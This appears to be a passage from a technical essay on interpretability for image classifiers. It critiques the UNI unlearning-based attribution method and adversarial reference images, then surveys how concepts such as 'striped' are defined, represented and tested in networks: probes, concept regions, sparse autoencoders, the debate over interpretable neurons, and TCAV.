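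Searching in the image corrects this. Pixel 2 has no effect on the original classifier's output, so the search leaves it at 1. Matching a confidence of 0.642 requires $2x'_1 = 0.586$, so pixel 1 drops by 0.707, from 1 to 0.293. Integrating from that reference gives pixel 1 all the credit, $0.881 - 0.642 = 0.24$, and pixel 2 none.

With the default settings, however, the search never reaches the match. A budget of 0.25 lets pixel 1 fall only to 0.75, where the confidence is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.818$, so pixel 1 gets a credit of 0.06. The budget sets the size of the drop, not the unlearned model, because the published algorithm rescales the change to the full budget in every round instead of just capping it. A step of ascent ten times as long would therefore produce exactly the same reference. So would a step a tenth as long, even though an exact match would then need a shift of only 0.07. In this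 classifier, unlearning determines only that the confidence should fall. It can do more when there are many categories, because the altered copy's output also determines which of the other categories should gain probability.

Suppose the weights in the example were (2, −1) instead, so that brightness in pixel 2 counts against the category. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives the two pixels scores in the ratio 2 to −1. UNI shifts each pixel in proportion to its weight, and the integration multiplies that shift by the weight again, so the scores are in the ratio of the squared weights, 4 to 1. Pixel 2 therefore gets a positive score, even though blacking it out would raise the confidence.

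The ratio also stays at 4 to 1 whatever the picture contains. In a linear classifier, then, UNI measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while a black reference measures what the pixel's present value adds. UNI shifts a pixel by an amount that doesn't depend on the pixel's brightness, so it should not share the black reference's problem with killer whales. But it also loses the distinction between evidence for a category and evidence against it. In a deep network, the gradient differs between photographs and can change direction along the path, so the maps vary and some scores can be negative. The path is so short, though, that something close to a squared gradient is still a reasonable first description of a UNI score.

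The example also casts doubt on the claim that UNI brings in no outside assumptions, since the budget and the way of measuring distance are both outside assumptions. If the budget limited the largest change to any pixel, both pixels would move by the same amount and the ratio would be 2 to 1. If it limited the sum of the changes, pixel 1 would get all the attribution. The classifier provides no basis for choosing among these measures.

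### References made by adversarial attack

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The search in UNI uses projected gradient descent, a standard way to make such pictures. An earlier method relies on adversarial examples openly. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, start from the observation that the probabilities of all the categories add up to 1. If a small change to the picture lowers the probability of "koala", it must raise the others by the same total. The gradient for the true category $t$ is therefore the negative of all the other gradients combined:

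$$\nabla_x F_t(x) = -\sum_{i \neq t}\nabla_x F_i(x)$$

So one can explain why a network chose "koala" by showing how it distinguished the koala from each other category. For a false category $i$, adversarial gradient integration changes the photograph step by step in the direction that raises $F_i$ fastest. It stops when $i$ becomes the network's top category, or after a maximum number of steps. At each step it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient for "koala", and adds up the results. The path is a curve, while UNI integrates along a straight line. The equation above holds at a single picture, and Pan and colleagues assume something similar holds for whole paths.

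ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so Pan and colleagues sample 20 false ones at random and add up the maps. With at most 20 steps per category, explaining one picture took about 15 seconds on a graphics card from 2016, though running the categories in parallel could bring this below one second. The separate maps can also be informative. In one photograph of a koala in a tree, only the animal stood out when the false category was "toilet tissue", but the trunk also stood out when it was "polecat". Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because polecats don't live in trees.

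Pan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For the Inception V3 network, its insertion score was 0.561, against 0.294 for integrated gradients with a black reference. Its gain over a plain gradient, which scored 0.537, was much smaller. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it did worst, with 0.048 against 0.036 for the plain gradient and 0.032 for integrated gradients. Pan and colleagues give more weight to insertion, arguing that very small deletion scores mean little because removing pixels can itself act as an adversarial attack.

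The calculation uses the adversarial example as its reference, although they describe their method as doing without one. The result still depends on the step size, the stopping rule and the false category, so *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) goes too far in arguing that the ambiguity disappears because an adversarial example is at least a well-defined reference for a given network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists adversarial references as a separate type, chosen because the network's output on them is meaningful in itself. On that view, an attribution from an adversarial reference compares two answers, such as "koala" and "polecat", and needn't involve absence.

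Another method, *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024), makes the comparison explicit. It takes a picture from a different category and changes the photograph until the network's activations in its second-to-last layer resemble those for that picture. The final photograph is the reference, and the steps taken to reach it form the path. Each pixel's score is a sum of products of two gradients, one for the original category and one for the resemblance to the other picture. In the two-pixel classifier, UNI's two gradients point along the same line, which produces the squared weights.

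### Results on six networks

Choi and colleagues tested UNI on ImageNet with four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-v2-small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and VGG-16) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny), which process a picture as a set of patches.

The first test measured whether confidence rises steadily along the path from the reference to the photograph, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that confidence never falls. On ResNet-18, UNI scored 0.97 and integrated gradients with a black reference scored 0.69. Across all six networks, UNI ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 and integrated gradients from 0.28 to 0.88.

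UNI would probably do well here even if unlearning had no value. Its search moves toward lower confidence and stops a short distance from the photograph, so confidence will usually rise steadily along the path back. A steady rise also doesn't guarantee a faithful map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) keeps the black reference but bends the path to avoid large gradients on irrelevant pixels. On ConvNeXt, its path had a correlation of only 0.46, against 0.99 for UNI, yet it scored best of all seven methods on MuFidelity, the test of whether attributions predict the effect of replacing random sets of pixels.

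UNI's MuFidelity scores ranged from 0.06 on EfficientNet to 0.18 on VGG. On ConvNeXt it scored 0.16, behind guided integrated gradients at 0.18 and adversarial gradient integration at 0.17. UNI tied with adversarial gradient integration on EfficientNet and Swin, and led it by 0.01 to 0.04 on the other three networks. UNI improved more clearly on ordinary integrated gradients, scoring higher on every network and roughly twice as high on ResNet-18 and VGG, though all of these correlations are weak.

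The deletion and insertion tests used 10,000 pictures and changed a tenth of the pixels at a time. The table compares UNI with integrated gradients (IG) and adversarial gradient integration (AGI).

| Network | Deletion, UNI | Deletion, IG | Deletion, AGI | Insertion, UNI | Insertion, IG | Insertion, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-v2-small | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
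| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion. UNI beat ordinary integrated gradients in every row of both tests, though adversarial gradient integration narrowly beat UNI in the deletion test on EfficientNet and ViT. UNI had the best insertion score on all six networks, leading the runner-up, which was not always one of the methods in the table, by 0.05 to 0.13. This is the strongest result in the paper, but Choi and colleagues describe the starting picture for insertion only as "featureless", and the choice of starting picture can change which method wins.

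The scores also don't show why UNI does better. If its attributions behave like squared gradients, the squaring might explain much of the improvement, whatever the reference. Results in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* make this plausible. IDGI, one of the methods compared there, keeps a black reference and a straight path, but divides each change in the output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. It beat ordinary integrated gradients in insertion and deletion on all six networks. On ViT-Base, insertion rose from 0.535 to 0.692 and deletion fell from 0.649 to 0.494.

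Those figures aren't directly comparable with UNI's. For integrated gradients with a black reference on a ViT-Base network, Choi and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.32 and a deletion score of 0.22, both far lower, so the details of the tests evidently matter more than the differences between methods. Separating the effect of unlearning from that of squaring would require running UNI against IDGI in the same tests, and also against a version of UNI's search that uses an ordinary adversarial target instead of the unlearned output. Choi and colleagues report neither comparison.

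The last results test robustness against an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, keeps the network's answer the same, and tries to make the attribution map as different as possible. The rank correlation between UNI's maps before and after the attack was between 0.27 and 0.32, while none of the four other methods exceeded 0.15. UNI's maps kept 35% to 41% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, compared with 15% to 26% for the others. UNI's maps are more stable than the alternatives, although the attack still rearranges most of the ranking. The comparison did not include guided integrated gradients or adversarial gradient integration.

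These tables also appear to contain an error, because the rows for ResNet-18 and Swin-Tiny are identical in both, for all five methods. A convolutional network and a transformer are unlikely to produce the same ten figures by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. If so, the robustness results cover only five networks, and it isn't clear which of the two the repeated row belongs to. The remaining rows show the same pattern, so the error barely affects the general conclusion.

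### Is the reference featureless?

Choi and colleagues call UNI's reference "featureless" for the particular network and photograph, and write that unlearning can erase or cover up the important features. By their own measurements, though, the photograph changes very little. They used LPIPS, which measures the visual difference between two pictures by comparing a network's internal responses to them, and is 0 for identical pictures. The distance between the reference and the photograph averaged 0.014 to 0.025 in one version of the measure and 0.001 to 0.004 in another, while ViT's confidence fell by 70% and ConvNeXt's by as much as 95%.

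The default budget also suggests that the reference stays close to the photograph. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.25 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.0006. That is a sixth of one step on the 256-step scale of ordinary image files, so saving the reference in such a file would round the change away and restore the photograph. The real change is uneven, and a few pixels may move by several steps, but a budget this small can't remove a zebra's stripes.

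A trial with language models gives more direct evidence. These models turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Choi and colleagues applied UNI to the embeddings to produce a reference. They used this reference to estimate the effects of internal activations, then compared the estimates with the effects measured by actually replacing the activations. On 100 prompts, the estimates had about half the error of those made with a random reference. But when Choi and colleagues converted each altered embedding back to the nearest word, they recovered the original input, so the reference still contained the complete text.

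A category's probability depends on the scores of competing categories too, so a large fall in confidence doesn't show that the network's evidence has gone. Suppose a network computes raw scores of 5 for "zebra" and 2 for "horse". If these are the only categories, the probability of "zebra" is $\sigma(5-2) = 0.953$. If a tiny change to the picture raises the horse score to 7 and leaves the zebra score at 5, the probability of "zebra" drops to $\sigma(5-7) = 0.119$. That is a fall of 87%, although the network's evidence for a zebra is unchanged. Integrating with the changed picture as the reference would highlight the pixels that affect the horse score, and the map would explain why the network favors "zebra" over "horse" in the original picture.

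Adversarial perturbations can work in this way, and none of UNI's published measurements rules it out. One could test this by comparing the raw score for the category on the two pictures, or by checking whether units that respond to stripes stop activating on the reference. If those units stop activating, the stripes are absent for the network, even though a person can still see them. The claim would then hold in the sense Choi and colleagues intend, since they define absence relative to the network. If the units stay active, the reference is an adversarial example that still contains the feature.

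Sundararajan and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty when they warned against using a doctored image of a microscope as the reference for explaining an image of an elephant. UNI avoids the worst of it because it alters the photograph being explained, so no foreign object can leave traces in the map. But Sundararajan and colleagues also concluded that a reference should carry no signal as well as have a low score, and UNI's reference meets the low-score condition much better than the no-signal condition.

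For medical imaging, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines a different kind of nearby reference, a perfect counterfactual, which is the same scan with only the signs of disease removed. With this reference, integrated gradients gives no credit to pixels outside the diseased area, because they are the same in both images. The paper tested this ideal reference, two kinds of computer-generated approximation to it, and an all-zero image, and the attribution maps became gradually worse in that order. UNI's reference is also close to the original image, but it still contains the signs of disease.

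However, the medical reference can hide a fault that UNI could reveal. A network might recognise a disease by a label in the corner of the scan that identifies the hospital where the sickest patients go. A reference that removes only the disease leaves the label in place, so the label receives no attribution, however much the network depends on it. UNI changes whatever the network's output is most sensitive to, including a label that no doctor would think to remove. A reference derived from the network, even one that is not featureless, may therefore be more useful for finding such shortcuts than a medically sensible one.

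UNI is less suited to comparing networks. Choi and colleagues show that it gives different maps for the same photograph on different networks, with grid-like patterns for ViT and smoother ones for convolutional networks. They take this as a sign that the maps reflect how each network works. But each network also has its own reference image, so part of the difference between two maps may come from the references rather than from how the networks treat the photograph.

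### In what sense the method unlearns

UNI borrows a technique from machine unlearning, gradient ascent on the weights. Choi and colleagues write that they draw inspiration from the "high-level principle" of machine unlearning. UNI does not try to match a network retrained without the forget set, which is the standard test for unlearning. Many of the photographs in the paper come from ImageNet's test set, which the networks never trained on. Retraining without such a photograph would produce the same network, apart from random variation, so perfect unlearning would leave the output unchanged and the reference would be the photograph itself. Even for a training photograph, removing that single example would normally leave the prediction almost unchanged.

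Choi and colleagues presented UNI as a talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, but there seems to be no independent replication of its ImageNet results and no detailed published criticism of them. Choi's list of work contained no follow-up as of March 2026. The November 2026 comparison that included IDGI left out UNI and used a black reference for integrated gradients as "standard practice".

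As a next step, Choi and colleagues suggest unlearning a group of examples that share a concept. That would be closer to what unlearning usually means, but it requires a way to decide which examples share a concept.

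## What counts as a concept in an image model?

Ablation needs a definition of the concept as much as unlearning does, because someone has to decide which activations represent stripes, for example. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), finds that researchers use the term "concept" in very different ways. One definition it cites allows "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), quotes a stricter one from Poeta and colleagues, under which concepts are "human-interpretable high-level features of the input data" that matter to the model's decisions.

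Under the stricter definition, "striped" is a concept for a network only if people understand what it means, something in the network varies with stripes, and the prediction depends on it. A network that sorts photographs by time of day might well have units that respond to stripes but don't affect its predictions. Stripes would then not be a concept for that network. This definition also makes it pointless to ask whether a network uses a concept, because anything the network doesn't use is not a concept for it. The three conditions are separate, and each needs its own evidence.

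### What people mean by "striped"

One way to define a concept is to show examples of it. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar define stripes by a set of pictures that have them, such as zebras, and an equal number that don't, such as cows. This works for anything one can photograph, whether or not it has a name. But zebras also have manes and live on the savannah, so the same two sets could equally define "has a mane" or "lives on the savannah". Adding tigers to the first set and lions to the second rules out both of these, because lions also have manes and live on the savannah, but other alternatives will remain.

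A prototype, as Poeta and colleagues use the term, reduces this approach to a single example. It might be a patch of an animal's flank from one training photograph. The network stores the patch in its weights and compares new images with it. Only networks designed to use prototypes have them.

Most of the field defines concepts using words. Lee and colleagues take a concept to be something that language can describe, such as an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, or a combination of entries such as "fluffy ear". The word "striped" covers zebras, deckchairs and barcodes, which a small set of pictures can't easily do. But this definition leaves out any visual pattern that has no name, however important that pattern is to the network.

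Knowing a definition doesn't guarantee that one can recognise the thing. Giunchiglia, Erculiani and Passerini (2021) give dictionary-style definitions of several kinds of daisy, including one described as a perennial native to central and northern Europe, and point out that most readers still couldn't sort photographs of them. They distinguish concepts that people define in words from concepts that people build up by seeing, and argue that the two do not match one to one. As someone approaches from a distance, we recognise first a person, then a man and finally Karl, so three verbal concepts describe the same person at different levels of detail. Similarly, "dog", "spaniel" and "ear" are all correct labels for a photograph of a spaniel, and an explanation that scores them separately may count the ear three times.

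One can also define the concept as a region of the image, here the outline of the zebra's coat. This suits methods that remove part of the input, because they can mask the region directly. But it doesn't work for concepts that describe the whole picture, such as "sunny" or "high contrast". It also fails to separate a property from the object that has it, since masking the coat removes the stripes along with most of the zebra.

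One definition from psychology treats an object as a bundle of attributes. *Help Me Identify* (Sampat, Patel and colleagues, 2024) follows Bruner and Austin, for whom learning a concept means finding the attributes that separate examples from non-examples, and applies this idea to visible attributes such as colour, shape and body parts. To identify a cardinal, the system asks a language model for a short description, turns each phrase into a yes-or-no question about the picture, and takes a majority vote. The phrases in the paper's example were "bright red", "long pointed beak" and "black eyes", but a cardinal's beak is short and thick. The system can still recognise the bird because two yes answers out of three are enough, but it could also accept a different bird with a long beak and black eyes.

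A forget set must either include or exclude each borderline image, whereas ordinary speech can leave such cases undecided. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts, who draw such boundaries for a living, and analysed 20 written definitions from the experts' work. The experts typically began by looking through representative images for the important visual signals. They then revised the definition as they came across doubtful images, which they had trouble finding. The examples therefore partly shaped the definition, although the usual procedure assumes that people start with a definition and choose examples to fit it.

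Wang and colleagues built a tool around this practice. It breaks a concept into at most three simpler ones joined by "and" or "or", lists kinds of image to include and exclude under each, and then shows the user batches of borderline images. In their running example, "healthy food", someone who includes salads has to decide whether to allow a creamy dressing, and may end up allowing a light drizzle. Non-experts used the tool to define such concepts in 18 sessions of 90 minutes each. The resulting classifiers scored 7.5% higher on F1, a measure that penalises both missed images and false alarms, than classifiers whose definitions a language model had broken down automatically. They scored over 3% higher than classifiers based on definitions the participants refined by hand. A subjective concept has no standard other than the user's own labels, so a higher score means a closer match to what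 that person decided.

Even "striped", which should be easier to define than the contested categories in content moderation, has doubtful cases, such as a tabby cat, ripples in sand, or a shirt with a single band across the chest. Each decision about whether an image counts as striped places it in the forget set or the retain set, and so changes the model that retraining would produce.

### How a network might represent stripes

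A hidden layer with $d$ neurons turns each image into $d$ activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point $h$. If the layer represents stripes, striped images should land in different places from other images. Existing definitions of a concept differ in what kind of pattern these points must form.

The simplest possibility is that a single neuron represents stripes, like the unit for aeroplanes that Bau and colleagues found. Its activation would then measure the concept, and setting it to zero would remove the concept. This definition leaves out anything the network spreads over several neurons.

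A direction gives every neuron a weight. A linear probe learns the weights $w$ and an offset $b$ from the two sets of example images, so that

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

for striped images and the sum is negative for the others. The list of weights is the concept vector. It points towards images with more stripes, so the concept comes in degrees, and researchers can add and compare the vectors of different concepts. Lee and colleagues cite a result in which "wood" plus "green" comes close to "tree". They also warn that a network may place "apron" close to "female", which is a bias that such comparisons can uncover. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

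The probe assumes that a flat boundary can separate striped from unstriped images, and Crabbé and van der Schaar explain why it might not. Suppose a layer with two neurons puts tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The next layer can easily tell the four animals apart because each is at a different corner of a square. But no flat boundary separates the striped animals from the others. If tigers and zebras were on one side and lions and cows on the other, the midpoint of each pair would be on the same side as that pair. Both midpoints are (0, 0), which can't be on both sides. Training the network on the animals' names did not require it to put the striped ones on the same side.

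The problem is rarer in practice than the drawing suggests, because real layers have hundreds of dimensions. Once the four clusters no longer lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. The difficulty returns when there are many clusters or when they are broad and overlap. Having many dimensions also creates the opposite problem, because with few enough examples a probe can fit almost any labelling, even a random one. A probe's accuracy is therefore meaningful only when measured on images it was not trained on.

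Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region of activation space. They measure how close a point $h$ lies to the $N$ striped examples $h_n^+$ and to the $N$ unstriped ones $h_n^-$:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_n^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_n^-)$$

The function $\kappa$ is large for points that are close together and small for distant ones. With one example at each corner of the square and $\kappa(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2/4}$, the tiger and zebra corners get a density of about +0.2 and the lion and cow corners about −0.2. The region for stripes can therefore have two separate pieces, one at each striped corner. To save computation, the published method draws the boundary with a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples. In tests on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, Crabbé and van der Schaar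 found that regions described the locations of concepts more accurately than directions did.

This flexibility can make an arbitrary grouping look like a concept. If tigers and zebras lie in opposite corners, the network may have no general representation of stripes, and the "striped" region may only be "tiger or zebra". Crabbé and van der Schaar would say that the network still encodes the concept, because striped and unstriped images land in different clusters. A good test would be a striped object from neither category, such as a deckchair. If it lands in the region, the region covers more than two animals a researcher chose to group together. A region also lacks the simple arithmetic of directions, since no single direction of movement makes every image more striped.

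Stripes also vary in ways that a single number can't record. Suppose a layer stores their angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, multiplied by their contrast. The angle is doubled because stripes look the same after half a turn. At full contrast, horizontal stripes land at (1, 0) and vertical ones at (−1, 0), so a direction that gives a positive value for one gives a negative value for the other. The plane containing both coordinates is a subspace that covers every angle, and the distance from the origin gives the contrast. A July 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that most interpretability work could adapt to features of this kind with little change if they still behave linearly. But the subspace has to stay small, because one with as many dimensions as the layer would contain every concept.

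### Learning a dictionary of concepts

All these definitions assume that somebody thought of stripes and collected examples. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without being told what to look for. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations $h$ of the first one from a long list of entries, only a few of which may be active at a time. In its simplest form it computes

$$\alpha = \max(0,\, Eh + b), \qquad h \approx W\alpha$$

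where each column of $W$ is a direction of fixed length, and $\alpha$ records how strongly each direction is present. Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $W$ to make

$$\|h - W\alpha\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \alpha_k$$

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the use of many entries. If one column becomes active for zebras, deckchairs and barcodes, a person can look at those images and name it "striped".

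The penalty is necessary because the dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons holds three concepts, stripes, fur and wheels, as three directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. The directions add up to zero, so an activation of length 1 along the stripes direction could mean "stripes at strength 1", "stripes at 1.5, fur at 0.5 and wheels at 0.5", or infinitely many other mixtures. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours stripes alone. If all three concepts are present equally, they cancel out and leave no trace. Packing more concepts than neurons into a layer, which researchers call superposition, therefore works only if few of the concepts occur together.

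Learned dictionaries are also useful outside interpretability. Wang and colleagues use one to group borderline images that share a visual characteristic, so a user can judge them together. Lee and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and suggested trying them on vision transformers.

A dictionary can include concepts that nobody anticipated, but its contents depend on the number of entries and on $\lambda$. With more entries, "striped" may split into "striped animal" and "striped fabric", and neither the single entry nor the split pair is the correct version. The entries are named afterwards, and some may be hard to name. The rebuilt activations are approximate, so the dictionary misses part of what the network computes. Photographs also have regularities that may let an autoencoder find a neat set of entries even in a network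 with random weights, so a neat dictionary is weak evidence that the network learned those concepts.

### The dispute over neurons

Researchers adopted dictionaries because individual neurons were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the most natural unit of a network's computation but a poor unit for human understanding, because many are polysemantic, responding to apparently unrelated things. In the standard example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of neurons.

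Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped to find some of the original evidence, now thinks the field misread it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes retraining InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained network. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so that a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. Superposition would instead have predicted neurons that mixed unrelated things.

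The essay also revisits the one published circuit that seemed to show superposition, in which a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata finds no later neuron that uses the combination.

These are the strongest results in the dispute for image models. They show that a good image classifier needn't have uninterpretable neurons. They help less with explaining an existing network, since the retrained InceptionV1 is a different network and the original still has its messy last layer. Cammarata does argue that even the messy neurons expand during training to respond to related things, but presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

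Cammarata's other main result comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one regards as "one thing". For example, a neuron that responds to zebras, deckchairs and barcodes has one job if "striped" counts as a concept, but three if only objects do.

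In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by describing each neuron primarily by what it does in the network's computation, and only secondarily by how similar its inputs are. They studied one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%, so the model's output at any moment depends mostly on a few strongly active neurons. They agree that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

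Anthropic has also returned to neurons, again in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a question about password-cracking software, where the program is John the Ripper, and for a question about the Gospels, where John is the author of the fourth. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look clearly polysemantic. Across the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though this measure would miss a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts at different times. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts, so a neuron can be interpretable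 without containing a whole fact.

Critics have questioned how far the Goodfire result extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open language models with the rise in loss limited to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons models had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it had to keep for each word or part of a word was about twenty times higher. Explanations based on neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

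Neurons may also be the right unit in some parts of a network and directions in others. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running list of activations called the residual stream, and later layers read from it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the pressure to save space is greater, but not in the neurons that compute within each layer. If that is right, a researcher would look for stripes in single neurons within a layer and in directions in the residual stream. Vision transformers have the same basic structure, so the language results may carry over to them, but none of the language studies tested this.

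### Features without names

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tried to name the neurons in each layer of four vision transformers. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a word fits a picture. For each of the 768 neurons in each of 12 layers, they took the pictures that activated it most, out of about 113,000, and searched 20,000 common English words for the one that best fitted those pictures without also fitting the rest. They kept only the labels that fitted better than the average for their layer.

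In the transformer's first layers, the most common neuron labels were colours. Textures and materials were prominent in the middle layers, and objects, animals and plants took over towards the end. A search for a neuron labelled "striped" should therefore include the middle layers, because a search of only the last layer might miss it. The number of different labels roughly doubled through the network, from under 100 in the early layers. ResNet50, a convolutional network, followed much the same progression. This is less surprising than in a transformer, because ResNet50's early filters cover only a small part of the image, whereas a transformer can combine information from the whole image from the first layer. Further training on bird species or blood cells reduced the number of different labels in the late layers.

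The procedure kept only 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer, so the results leave out more than half of them. Keeping every neuron above the average also guarantees similar numbers in every layer, so the study can't show whether some layers are easier to interpret than others. In an earlier user study of the labelling method, 20–30% of neurons had no simple label. Labels can also be coarse. Nineteen neurons in the first layer of one network were all labelled "green", but they may respond to different shades or to green in different parts of the image, and the word list has no separate entries for these.

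Dorszewski and colleagues tried to label the 768 outputs that each layer adds to the residual stream, whereas Goodfire's claims in the later dispute concern the neurons inside the layer, before that step. If Linsefors is right, we would expect concepts to overlap in the outputs, so the many unlabelled outputs are weak evidence about whether the inner neurons are readable.

### Concepts that come together

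Lee and colleagues object more generally that the field treats concepts as a loose list and neglects the relations between them. A head is part of a person and a dog is a kind of pet, and such relations make up much of what people mean by these words. A network may relate concepts differently. In one comparison that Lee and colleagues reproduce, WordNet groups animals by zoology, while the last layer of a small ResNet groups them by their usual backgrounds. A network could score well on each concept separately and still have learned the wrong relations.

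If a method reports only that a picture contains "striped" and "horse", its scores are the same for a zebra-like animal and for an ordinary horse under a striped blanket, because they omit how the two concepts are related. Lee and colleagues propose representing concepts by regions or distributions, partly because concepts in large object detectors overlap and split into subconcepts, which a single vector can't express. They also suggest cone-shaped regions, which would let a method combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Testing these research proposals would require images labelled for relations as well as concepts, which are expensive to produce.

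Some concepts are hard to isolate because they are related to others. Most pictures of a car also contain wheels, and wheels are round. Lee and colleagues point out that replacing "round" with "rectangular" throughout a network would therefore affect "wheel" and "car" too. Likewise, if every striped animal in the example set has a mane, a probe cannot distinguish stripes from manes, and its concept vector may represent a mix of both. Examples of striped fabric would break this correlation, but if the network represents fabric and fur in different places, the new vector would miss the stripes on a zebra.

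Even a clean vector shows only that information about stripes is present at that layer. The region method scores how strongly a category relates to a concept by the fraction of the category's images that fall inside the concept's region. For zebras and stripes, this score should be close to 1 in any network that represents stripes, even one that recognises zebras entirely by their outline. Concept vectors allow a more direct test, which takes the dot product of the vector and the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to the activations. A positive result means that slightly more stripes would raise the score. Saturation can hide an effect in this test, as it does with gradients on pixels, whereas removing the vector entirely tests a larger change. If the vector mixes stripes and manes, both the gradient test and removal will attribute some of the mane's effect to stripes.

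## How is a concept removed from a network's activations, and what does the change show?

To test whether a network uses the information that a concept vector captures, researchers either move the activations slightly along the vector and measure how the score changes, or remove the concept from the activations and compare the predictions before and after.

### Sensitivity to a concept vector

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures the response to a slight move. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect photographs of striped things, which need not come from the training data, and a set of random photographs. They fit a linear probe to the activations that both sets produce at one layer, and scale the resulting concept vector $v$ to length 1. For a picture with activations $h$, the sensitivity of the zebra score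 $F$ to stripes is the dot product described earlier:

$$S = \nabla_h F(h) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra pictures in which $S$ is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the network's zebra score in 90% of those pictures.

Even two random sets of pictures yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with a new random set each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

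They also checked TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew how much each concept mattered. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in the others some captions were random words. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the object itself. All four networks could still recognise cabs, and TCAV scored the image above the caption in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of random captions in training, and so did the TCAV score for the image. When 50 people judged two of these networks from pixel attribution maps, they identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

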